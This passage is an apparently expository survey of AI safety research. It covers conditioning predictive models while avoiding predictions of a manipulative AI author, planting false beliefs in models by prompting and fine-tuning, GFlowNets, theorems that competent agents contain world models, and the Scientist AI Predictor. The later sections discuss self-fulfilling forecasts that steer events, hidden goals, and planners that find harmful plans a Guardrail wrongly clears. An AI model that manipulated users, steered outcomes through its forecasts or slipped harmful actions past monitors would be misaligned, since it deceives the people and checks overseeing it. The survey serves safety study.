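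Useful conditions are often more like the ten heads. The same participant imagined weather that changes turnout in key districts so that politicians who favour strict AI regulation win. Each day's weather is ordinary, but the overall pattern is so convenient that the model might infer that an AI had arranged it. The condition helps only if it reduces the chance of dangerous AI more than it increases this suspicion.

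The effects of fine-tuning may depend on explanations in a similar way. *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), a brief summary of work by Anthropic's alignment team, mentions that training a model on harmful code without context makes it behave maliciously. This behavior disappears when prompts in the training data explicitly request such code. Plausibly, the request explains the harmful code without implying that its author is malicious.

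The improbability of a predicted world is also separate from the difficulty of the work requested. A model might assign a probability near 1 to someone proving a particular theorem within ten years, yet be unable to write the proof. Conversely, any specific list of random weather is very improbable but easy to write. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for no more than the model can do, because requesting more impressive work makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the result. They suggest trying a series of increasingly unlikely conditions and stopping when the quality of the work stops rising.

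### Whether a manipulator could foresee the condition

A commenter on Lucassen and Hubinger's post questioned the assumption that a manipulative AI would know what users will ask for. If the AI has to guess and is right with probability p, the factor is p/x instead of 1/x. Users could make p small by choosing at random among many conditions that work equally well.

The reply was that choosing the condition at random achieves no more than using a less specific one. Suppose four helpful events each have a probability of 1/8 and only one can happen. If the user always conditions on the same event, a manipulator can make that event happen, and the odds of manipulation rise eightfold. If the user picks one at random, the manipulator guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so the odds double. Conditioning on "one of the four happens", which has a probability of 1/2, also doubles them.

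The reply is correct for this example, though its author wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning random choice. Randomising may still be useful in practice. A prompt made of realistic documents usually has to describe one specific event, and choosing at random among such prompts keeps the risk as low as it is under the broader condition. Tests of current language models provide little evidence about this assumption, because it concerns the abilities of an AI that would exist only in the predicted world.

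### Whether the model's probabilities are reliable

The calculation uses the model's probabilities, which may differ from the user's. Suppose a user thinks a condition has a probability of 1 in 100, while the model gives it 1 in 100,000. If the prior odds of manipulation are 1 to 10,000, the user expects a 1 per cent risk of manipulation, but the actual risk is 91 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for its probabilities first, though they expect this to be harder for alternative versions of the present than for future events.

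They also tested whether an early GPT-3.5 model would classify newspaper articles as authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. Yet it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. That model is long out of date, and a few such tests don't measure calibration, which would require comparing many stated probabilities with how often the events occurred.

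Later training with reinforcement learning can also cause distribution collapse. How often the model gives an answer may then be a poor guide to how probable that answer was under the original predictor.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that language models learn to simulate many characters from their original training data, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a chat model is still a conditioned predictor in an important sense, but the character it predicts is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues wanted the model to predict human researchers so that they could avoid relying on an AI author.

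### Whether a prompt works as an observation

If a news report is improbable enough, the model may infer that someone invented it as a prompt. It might then predict how a person would continue writing the prompt, instead of what would happen if the report were true. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can hide from a strong model that a report is invented, because many things are easier to check than to fake. They have more hope for a model that detects the prompt but still predicts what would follow if the report were true.

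*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) finds that a chat model can distinguish its own writing from that of people and other models, often after a sentence or two. Earlier work found this ability in some chat models but not in models that had only been pretrained. If a user asks a chat model to write the fake news reports, the reports may therefore give that model evidence that their author is an AI.

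Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models accept false facts. They had another model write twenty convincing prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. Llama 3.3 70B then applied the fact in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from it. But it often gave up the fact when challenged, and its internal activity differed from that for true statements. This is partly encouraging for the proposal, since a model can work out the consequences of a claim without accepting it.

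Fine-tuning came closer to providing real evidence. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 invented documents about each fact, mixed with ordinary web text. Most of the resulting beliefs held up when challenged, and the model's internal representations of them resembled those of genuine knowledge. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. If this pattern extends to whole imagined worlds, conditioning will be least reliable for the most improbable requests.

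Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested prompts more directly by putting a false fact in a marked part of the prompt and counting how often the model acted on it without citing the prompt as its source. An ordinary Qwen3-8B chat model did so 9 per cent of the time on simple questions. They also used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. For the ordinary model, terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often when its prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact.

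They then trained the model on documents about many other false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. After training on 100 facts, the model acted on new ones without citing the prompt 65 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent after 10,000 facts. Internal signs that the model represented the facts as false fell to about the level for true facts. Such training might make a prompt work more like an observation, though the model still gave up its new beliefs under pressure more readily than models fine-tuned on a single fact.

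The method also worked less well for events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. The model had no information about these events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt. A request for research from the future would rely on evidence about such events.

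## The reverse direction: inference done by control, and world models inside agents

Control methods can also solve inference problems. Suppose a chemist has a program that scores how well a molecule should bind to a protein, and wants a varied set of molecules in which better binders appear more often. This is a sampling problem, and it is hard because there are too many molecules to list. One solution is to train a policy that builds molecules piece by piece.

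### Building objects in proportion to their scores

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks (GFlowNets) in 2021 for problems like this one. A GFlowNet starts with an empty object and adds one part at a time. The trained network should produce a finished object x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the score of x and Z is the sum of the scores of all finished objects. The designer doesn't need to know Z.

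The method treats probability like water flowing from the empty object, through the partly built ones, to the finished ones. Let F(s) be the flow through a partly built object s. The forward policy P_F(s′ | s) is the share of that flow that goes on to s′, and the backward policy P_B(s | s′) is the share of the flow into s′ that came from s. Both describe the same stream, so they must satisfy the balance condition

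F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′)

If this holds at every step, and the flow into each finished object equals its score, then following the forward policy produces each object with probability proportional to its score.

For example, suppose the objects are bags of two marbles, each red or blue:

| Bag | Score | Target probability | Orders of building it | Probability without a correction for order |
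|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two red | 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.375 |
| One of each | 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Two blue | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.125 |

The mixed bag can be built by adding either colour first, and here the backward policy assigns half of the bag's flow to each order. The flow through a single red marble is then 3 + 1 = 4, and the flow through a single blue marble is 1 + 1 = 2. The forward policy starts with red with probability 4/6, and then adds a second red with probability 3/4. It produces the mixed bag with probability 4/6 × 1/4 + 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/3, as required.

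Calculating the flows this way is impractical in a large problem, so a neural network learns them instead. One training method reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of the balance condition.

### The same problem as reinforcement learning

*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) proves that finding the forward policy is a maximum-entropy control problem. Earlier researchers had shown this only when there is a single way to build each object, and a 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues concluded that the connection held only in that case. The obstacle was that if the only reward is log R(x) at the end, maximum-entropy control gives weight R(x) to every order of building x. The mixed bag is therefore counted twice and gets double the weight it should, as in the last column of the table.

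Tiapkin and colleagues remove the double counting by adding a reward of log P_B(s | s′) to each building step. In the example, the step that completes a mixed bag has an added reward of log ½, or −0.69, which cancels the doubling.

The proof works backwards from the finished objects, using the recursion for maximum-entropy control. A finished object has value log R(x), which is also log F(x). Now take an unfinished object s, and suppose that V(s′) = log F(s′) for every object s′ that could come next. Then

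Q(s, s′) = log P_B(s | s′) + log F(s′) = log F(s → s′)

where F(s → s′) is the flow along that step. The recursion sets V(s) to the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, s′) over the possible next steps. That sum is all the flow leaving s, so V(s) = log F(s). The best policy chooses s′ with probability exp(Q(s, s′) − V(s)), which is F(s → s′)/F(s), and this is the forward policy.

The entropy term must have a weight of exactly 1. The 2021 experiments used other weights and gave no rewards for intermediate steps, which explains why reinforcement learning converged to the wrong distribution.

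The value of any policy also measures how well it samples:

value = log Z − KL(policy's building sequences ‖ target building sequences)

In the marble example, the best possible value is log 6, or 1.79 nats. Choosing each colour by coin toss gives 1.66 nats, and the difference of 0.13 nats is the divergence from the target.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Munchausen DQN, an existing relative of soft Q-learning, against three specialised GFlowNet methods. In a molecule task with about 10¹⁶ states, it matched the target distribution better than two of them and about as well as the third, and found more distinct high-scoring molecules than all three. When every method used a fixed backward policy, Munchausen DQN learned fastest on small grid problems. The specialised methods can also learn the backward policy, and one of them sometimes did better when it was learned. The proof covers only a fixed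 backward policy.

A GFlowNet has a policy and a value function, but its actions change only the object it is constructing. Each action has one certain result, so exact conditioning cannot favor lucky outcomes, as it does when results are random. Because a GFlowNet has no outside environment to influence, finding a value function inside one would be poor evidence that it pursues goals in the world.

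### Steering noise towards a target

Other samplers do the same in continuous spaces by controlling a random process. Suppose a particle starts at a fixed point and drifts at random for a set time. Without control, it ends at x with probability density p(x). The designer wants the density target(x), so the controller pays the usual energy cost for each push, plus a final cost of

log [p(x) / target(x)]

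As in Kappen's problems, the best control reweights the uncontrolled paths by exp(−cost). The final density becomes p(x) × target(x)/p(x), which is the target. If the uncontrolled particle ends up on the left or right equally often, and the target puts 80 per cent of the probability on the left, the final cost is −0.47 on the left and 0.92 on the right. Reweighting changes the probabilities of left and right from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2.

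If the designer knows the target density only up to a normalizing constant Z, the minimum of the control objective is −log Z, so solving the control problem also gives Z. In practice a neural network approximates the best control, and its errors carry over to the samples. Unlike an ordinary diffusion model, this kind of sampler needs no examples from the target, only a way to compute the unnormalized density of a candidate.

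### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an already competent agent must know. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to infer the goal. Their theorem covers the remaining case, in which a policy and its goals determine the world model.

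The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state, takes a goal as input and never randomises. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

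The method of extraction is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens with probability 0.3. The tester gives it a goal with two alternatives. It can turn left first and then make the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or it can turn right first and make the door open more than k times. The robot can't influence the door's odds, so it should choose whichever result is more likely:

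| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 31 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

A perfect agent first turns left when k is 30. The tester subtracts one half, divides by the number of pushes, and gets an estimate of 0.295. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, but it must still switch at 29, 30 or 31, so the estimate lies between 0.285 and 0.305. The tester only needs to see the agent's first move for each goal. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

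For a transition with true probability P, the general guarantee is

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A goal with a hundred pushes has depth 201, because each push requires reaching the door and then getting a particular result. With δ = 0.2, the bound for the door is about 0.05, which is looser than the calculation above because it must hold in every case. The bound is of little use for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the permitted error would be more than three times the probability itself.

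The result also depends on goals that extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only ever aims at the next state, we can't infer a bound on any transition probability from its choices, even if they are optimal. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

### The experiments

The test environment had 20 states and five actions, and the agents learned about it from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The extraction program used only the agents' choices. Its average error was 0.171 with 500 steps of experience and goals built from ten attempts, and 0.031 with 10,000 steps and 600 attempts. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the error still fell roughly as the theorem predicts as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

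These agents were model-based by design, estimating the transition probabilities from experience and planning with the estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model the experimenters knew was there. It doesn't test the more surprising part of the theorem, that an agent trained without an explicit model must contain one too.

### What competence implies

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, because training an agent to reach many distant goals is at least as hard as learning how its environment works. They also suggest extracting models from capable agents to help check whether the agents' plans are safe.

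The theorem concerns the information in a policy, and Richens and colleagues say that it does not show how the agent uses it. An enormous table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem. Its entries would together determine the transition probabilities, but no part of it would be a model that an engineer could remove and run. Looking up a move would also involve no planning.

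The theorem also gives no reason to believe the converse, that an accurate predictor must contain an agent. A table of transition probabilities can predict accurately, but it doesn't select actions by itself.

An agent's competence can show more than accurate prediction of recorded behaviour can. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that the model recovered from a competent agent describes interventions, provided that the agent's choices act as interventions in its environment. Even a perfect model of interventions does not generally determine counterfactuals, such as whether the door would have opened on a particular occasion if the robot had pulled it instead.

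Some older claims that agents must contain models are weaker than they sound. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, usually summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that a certain kind of optimal regulator acts deterministically, which a regulator can do by taking the same action in every state.

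### Random choices and unnatural goals

Real agents often randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents if their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. For the door, with 100 pushes and a failure rate of 0.2, the guaranteed error rises from about 0.05 to 0.08.

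Nayebi also allows random choices, and requires good performance only on average over the test goals. The argument measures how much of the achievable success is lost by betting wrongly. If the two sides have chances of 0.8 and 0.2, always choosing wrongly loses 75 per cent of it, so an agent that loses only 3 per cent on that bet can choose wrongly at most 4 per cent of the time. If the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, always choosing wrongly loses only about 4 per cent. An agent can therefore perform well without knowing which side of a close bet is better.

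The goals in the original proof are also very complex. "At most 30 openings in 100 pushes" allows about 5 × 10²⁵ sequences of results, and the formal goal includes each one as a separate alternative. Cifuentes proves that goals with two alternatives are enough. For example, the tester can offer the robot a choice between the door opening once and the door staying shut several times in a row. A perfect robot prefers three failures (probability 0.34) to one opening (0.30), but prefers one opening to four failures (0.24). These two choices show that the door's probability of opening is between 0.28 and 0.32. Richens and colleagues used these simpler goals in their experiments.

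### What an agent cannot see

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state. Cifuentes removes this assumption and finds, strangely, that an optimal agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. This works because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After placing its bet, the agent can wander at random until it has tried the action often enough, without ever knowing that it succeeded. The only skill it needs is placing the right bet, which requires knowing the odds. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to observations, and that it might fail if delay were penalized.

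Nayebi reaches a more limited conclusion by testing agents on what they can observe. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so good performance doesn't generally reveal the true transition probabilities. But good performance does require the agent's memory to distinguish between two histories when they lead to clearly different predictions on the tests. This setting seems closer to that of a real robot, which has to act on what its cameras show. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also removes the task description. An agent that has to work out its task from experience must hold in memory any knowledge of the world it needs to do so.

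### Agents that are good at some things

The most direct criticism is of the requirement that the agent be competent at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent that chooses actions from the current state and goal alone can't keep its failure rate under any fixed bound below 1 as goals get deeper, because small weaknesses compound. If an agent is 1 per cent less likely than the best agent to get through some step, and a goal requires that step 300 times, it is about 5 per cent as likely as the best agent to succeed. Richens and colleagues say that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can reach sufficiently deep goals. But the suboptimal agents that Lu, Wu and colleagues describe can meet that condition only up to some depth, which limits how accurate a model the theorem can guarantee.

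Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. At a depth of 100, their guarantee allows an error of 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the task used a pen and paper at uncertified transitions. Certification requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so the method is useful for auditing an agent in a known environment but not for learning how an unknown environment works. Lu and colleagues also prove that, outside the certified transitions, a wrong model of the world can make an incompetent agent's behaviour look competent.

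*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly derives a partial model, limited to the actions available in a given situation. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much information an optimal policy for a single goal gives about the environment. Such a policy would be optimal in only some of the possible environments, so knowing the policy rules out the others. On this view, an agent can contain a world model to a greater or lesser degree.

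### When the model includes the agent

All these theorems keep the agent separate from the environment it models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead studies agents that predict their own actions together with everything else, as a language model trained on records of both would. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. This was a mistake for the imitator that had never seen the patient's test results. But when two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, one copy's choice is evidence about the other's. Meulemans and colleagues' agent therefore cooperates, whereas an agent that treats its choice as an independent intervention defects.

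## The Scientist AI Predictor: an attempt to keep a predictor from becoming a planner

An accurate world model does not have to choose actions, but AI safety researchers have disagreed since at least 2012 about whether developers could build a powerful predictor without also building an agent.

In that year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for neglecting what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and shows it to a driver, who can ignore it. In his view, a far more capable system could work out which action would best serve a goal, then display it with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that such a system would still have to search through plans and predict their effects,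 and that people cannot check a complicated plan as easily as a route.

Karnofsky's tool is a planner that leaves the last step to somebody else. The Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues set out formally in July 2026, is more cautious. Its central component, the Predictor, only estimates probabilities. A separate, human-readable program selects any actions.

### Predicting one's own decisions

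The design assumes that prediction and planning are different enough to keep apart. Yudkowsky (2025) thinks they are, and called them "incredibly distinct as structures of cognitive work" in the comments on his post *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. He was objecting to active inference, and said that equations that add the two are like a town sign that adds up the town's elevation, population and founding year. He accepts that human brains reuse some predictive machinery to send control signals, but considers this bad design.

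One commenter agreed for problems with a few possible actions, but not for tasks like writing a blog post, where a plan has many parts that can be combined. The choice to write for readers like Alice or readers like Bob depends on whether the post will include a certain idea, which in turn depends on who the readers are. The writer therefore has to predict one choice while making the other. Another commenter added that this loop may be unavoidable, because a more intelligent planner is harder to predict.

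Suppose a post for Alice with the idea is worth 10, a post for Bob without it is worth 8, and the other two combinations are worth 2. A writer who sees a 30 per cent chance of including the idea expects 4.4 from writing for Alice and 6.2 from writing for Bob. The writer therefore picks Bob and then leaves the idea out, because a post for Bob is better without it. A writer who starts from 70 per cent expects 7.6 and 3.8, picks Alice and includes the idea. Each forecast leads the writer to do what it rated more likely, but the 70 per cent forecast leads to a post worth 10 instead of 8. With two choices the writer could compare all four combinations, but with thirty yes/no choices there are more than a billion.

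This is a good reason to think that planners need to predict themselves, but it doesn't make predicting the same as deciding. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a draft philosophy paper, distinguishes asking whether you will lose from asking whether to lose. You answer the first question with evidence and the second with reasons for acting, although deciding also gives you a belief about your future.

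The commenter's argument also doesn't imply that a predictor of outside events must plan. Forum participants have disagreed about whether it must. One pointed out that people solve hard problems partly by choosing what to think about and which strategies to try, so some difficult predictions may require a kind of goal-directed thought. Another replied, in effect, that statistics and machine learning have improved world models for decades without drifting towards planning. That record is less reassuring now that developers routinely train predictors further with rewards.

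### Claims and facts

A language model learns to continue text that people wrote, and much of that text expresses what people want. Bengio and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up human drives such as self-preservation this way, without anyone noticing. They propose using a program to label each record before training as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else is labeled a communication act, with its source and date. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but it would not record the claim itself as a fact.

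When the Predictor learns from a claim, it must also estimate whether the claim is true, since its truth is one possible reason why somebody made it. Suppose a new drug has a 20 per cent chance of working, and its maker would announce success with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.5 if it does not. The chance of an announcement is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

and once the announcement appears, the chance that the drug works is 0.18/0.58, or 31 per cent. A model that imitates the maker will often say that the drug works. The Predictor should answer 31 per cent.

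Its target in every case is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where x is the context of a question, y is the statement in doubt, Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records, and P₀ is a broad prior over causal models of the world. The training objective must have this posterior as its only minimum. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it reports the probability that the prior and the data support, so an honest answer can still be wrong. For hard questions a second network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

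This changes the problem that a predicted research paper might be written by a hostile AI, because the user can ask whether a result is true instead of what the paper's author would write next. If the evidence pointed to a hidden malicious agent, an accurate posterior would also assign a high probability to the harm the agent would do.

Much of this is still a specification. The paper lists what the labelling program must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and the Predictor would have to start from scratch instead of from an existing language model. Inside the network, the statement "the drug works" might also mean that a reliable person would say so, rather than that the drug works. Bengio and colleagues argue that the literal meaning explains more of the data more compactly, but they list this as a premise that experiments would have to check.

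### How accurate forecasts can steer events

An honest predictor can still influence what it predicts. Take a bank whose customers read the forecasts. If the predictor announces a 5 per cent chance that the bank will fail this month, few people withdraw their money and the chance really is 5 per cent. If it announces 99 per cent, there is a run on the bank and the chance really is 99 per cent. Score each forecast by its squared error, with failure counting as 1 and survival as 0:

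| Announced chance of failure | True chance after the announcement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Both announcements are calibrated, but the one that ruins the bank gets the better score, because a near-certain event is easier to predict than a doubtful one. If a company releases many versions of a predictor and keeps those with the smallest errors, it will favour versions whose forecasts cause bank runs. This happens even if nobody intends it and every forecast is honest. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, mentions a preference for predictable worlds as one way hidden goals might emerge.

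Bengio and colleagues address this with consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the Predictor's released answers. The rule covers the objective, the updates to the network and the choice of which version to keep. A guess about fixed data, such as a hidden word in an old text or whether a bank failed in 2008, can't make itself come true. One forum participant has called such guesses "postdictions". If people later record what followed one of the Predictor's announcements, the rule still allows that record into the dataset for a new training run, as an ordinary observation.

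The rule would even forbid developers from testing two versions of the Predictor on users and keeping the one that does better, which is a common practice with other products.

There is also a formal version, based on symmetry. In the paper's example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals whatever probability the Predictor announces, within limits of ¼ and ¾. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so a Predictor could steer the marker without making an error. Suppose the Predictor must treat mirror-image situations alike. If it announces 0.7 at position −3, it has to announce 0.3 at position 3. It then cannot steer the marker towards position 5 from both −3 and 3, since that would require announcing a probability above ½ at each.

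It can still push the marker towards 0, however, because 0 is its own mirror image. A Predictor that announces ¾ to the left of 0 and ¼ to the right satisfies the symmetry, and in the long run it keeps the marker within one step of 0 for 78 per cent of the time. If it always announced ½, the marker would typically be about ten steps from 0 after 100 moves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also require only the training process to be symmetrical, because a half-trained network is bound to make lopsided errors. From a symmetrical starting point, training could still produce a Predictor that pushes towards 5, but it would be equally likely to produce one that pushes towards −5.

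### Choosing what to announce

Clean training takes away the reward for causing a bank run, but something still has to choose between 5 and 99 per cent. In the Scientist AI, the Predictor treats its own announcement as an intervention. An announcement q is self-consistent if

q = Q(failure | do(announce q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. If it treated the announcement as evidence, as a self-deluding imitator treats its own actions, a figure of 99 per cent would suggest that the bank had been in trouble all along. Under an intervention, only later events can change.

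Both figures pass this test. The outer program, which the paper calls the Scaffold, then picks one by a rule that people have written and audited, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. Under that rule, it announces 5 per cent. This is small-scale planning, because the program compares two actions by their consequences and chooses the better one. The design allows this because the rule is in plain code and not hidden in the Predictor's weights.

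Sometimes no announcement is self-consistent. Suppose drivers stay at home whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam exceeds 50 per cent, so that jams happen 10 per cent of the time after a higher forecast and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. The best the Scaffold can do is announce 50 per cent, which is wrong by 40 points. Economists showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists if people's reactions change gradually, without such jumps. Heitzig thinks the more common problem is that several different announcements are self-consistent.

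Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. Either 0.1 or 0.9 would prove correct if the oracle announced it. Her question doesn't determine which figure to give, so the oracle has to choose on other grounds, and its choice is a decision about her company. Some earlier proposals avoid this by asking how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that somebody does read it, so the answer describes a situation other than the actual one.

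His own proposal is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule. People may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, or on none. The set is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result from these responses. Several sets may qualify, but a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that one of them is contained in all the others, and the oracle reports that smallest set.

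The procedure for finding it starts with the probability of the event if the oracle gives no answer. It then adds the probabilities that would result from announcing any selection of the values found so far, and repeats this until nothing new appears. For example, a product might have a 10 per cent chance of selling out if the oracle gives no answer. Announcing 10 per cent raises the chance to 14, announcing 14 raises it to 16.4, and so on towards 20. If answers must be intervals and buyers respond only to the highest figure in them, the oracle reports "between 10 and 20 per cent".

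The bank example shows a drawback of this rule. Suppose customers also go by the highest figure, and the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the oracle says nothing. The procedure starts at 5 per cent and stops there, because announcing 5 per cent leaves the chance at 5 per cent. But if silence would alarm people and start a run, the procedure starts and stops at 99 per cent, even though announcing 5 per cent would have been just as accurate and would have saved the bank. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every self-fulfilling figure instead of choosing one. For the bank, it reports both 5 and 99 per cent, and customers who go by the higher figure still start the run.

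So the audited rule does better in this case if its designers have specified the right harm. It helps the founder less, unless somebody first decides which outcome for her company counts as harmful. Heitzig's rule leaves nothing to choose, so a hidden preference can't influence the result at that step. Both rules depend on honest estimates of how people would react to each possible announcement, and the trained network that produces the estimates might not give honest ones.

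### The chance of a dangerous Predictor

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm both if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by α or more. With α = 1, the Scaffold withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, because the log-odds rise by 1.10.

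This check is called the Guardrail, and it relies on the same Predictor whose answers it screens. A network that underestimated the danger of its own answers would pass. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a Predictor dangerous if its use behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm, as the honest posterior measures them, by more than a set limit compared with releasing nothing. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training has produced such a Predictor at any given step:

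P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose we sort every network that random initialisation could produce into bands of nearly equal training loss, which measures overall distance from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise the share of dangerous networks within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and training raises the share at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous network is at most one in a million. If training can raise the share a billionfold, the bound is 1 and provides no guarantee.

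The proof is short. Whatever band the trained network falls into, its chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad times the original share in that band. No band's share exceeds R_shell, so the chance is at most C_bad times R_shell in every band, and therefore also when averaged over the bands. The harder part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small, which the paper argues for but does not prove.

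The argument about R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users badly, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If one network in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of networks that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

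The paper presents the figure only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. The errors of a neural network often have a common cause. A Predictor that fails to understand how slow psychological pressure works could misjudge all 10,000 replies for that one reason. If one network in 1,000 has that blind spot, the share of dangerous networks is at least 1 in 1,000. The paper accepts that such a systematic misunderstanding would count as dangerous, but argues that it should be rare and that there would be no reason for training to favour it.

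The same answer supports a small C_bad. Consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favors dangerous networks, so it could concentrate on them only if danger happened to be linked to the quantities that do guide training. According to an appendix, this argument could fail because a network can change a great deal in some directions with little effect on its loss. If harmful errors lie along those directions, dangerous networks may be common even in low-loss bands.

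Neither factor can be computed in practice. Researchers could train many networks, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Sampling random networks is not much help either, since the accurate groups are the ones that matter and hardly any random network would be as accurate as a trained one.

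The bound also assumes that the honest posterior would be safe behind the Guardrail. It might not be, because small risks can add up. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5 all pass a threshold of 1, but if their effects accumulate, the odds grow 148-fold, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1.5 per cent. An honest Predictor will also underrate a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. For readers who doubt the argument about C_bad, the paper gives a simpler result. With enough computation the Predictor approaches the honest posterior, so if that posterior is safe, the Predictor is safe in the limit. This result does not show that the networks produced earlier in training are safe.

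### Building a planner around the Predictor

The most obvious objection is that anyone with access to the Predictor can use it to plan by comparing its forecasts for different actions. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and their theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that other people build on the Predictor.

They reply that the planning is then at least visible. Its goal and search are in code that people can audit, and the Predictor can estimate the harm from each proposed action before the program takes it. This is an advantage over an agent whose goals are somewhere in its weights. But it does not protect against a user who writes a harmful goal into the code and leaves out the Guardrail.

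Even when the user means well, a planner that searches through many actions can undermine the case for a small R_shell, which depends on dangerous errors being uncoordinated. Suppose the Guardrail wrongly clears one harmful plan in 10,000, at random. That may be tolerable if people propose a few plans a day. But if a program generates a million harmful plans that would achieve its goal, about 100 of them will pass, and nothing makes the program avoid those. Diffuser's designers had the same concern after finding that planners exploit errors in a learned model. A Predictor can therefore be part of a dangerous system even if nothing in its training favoured harm.

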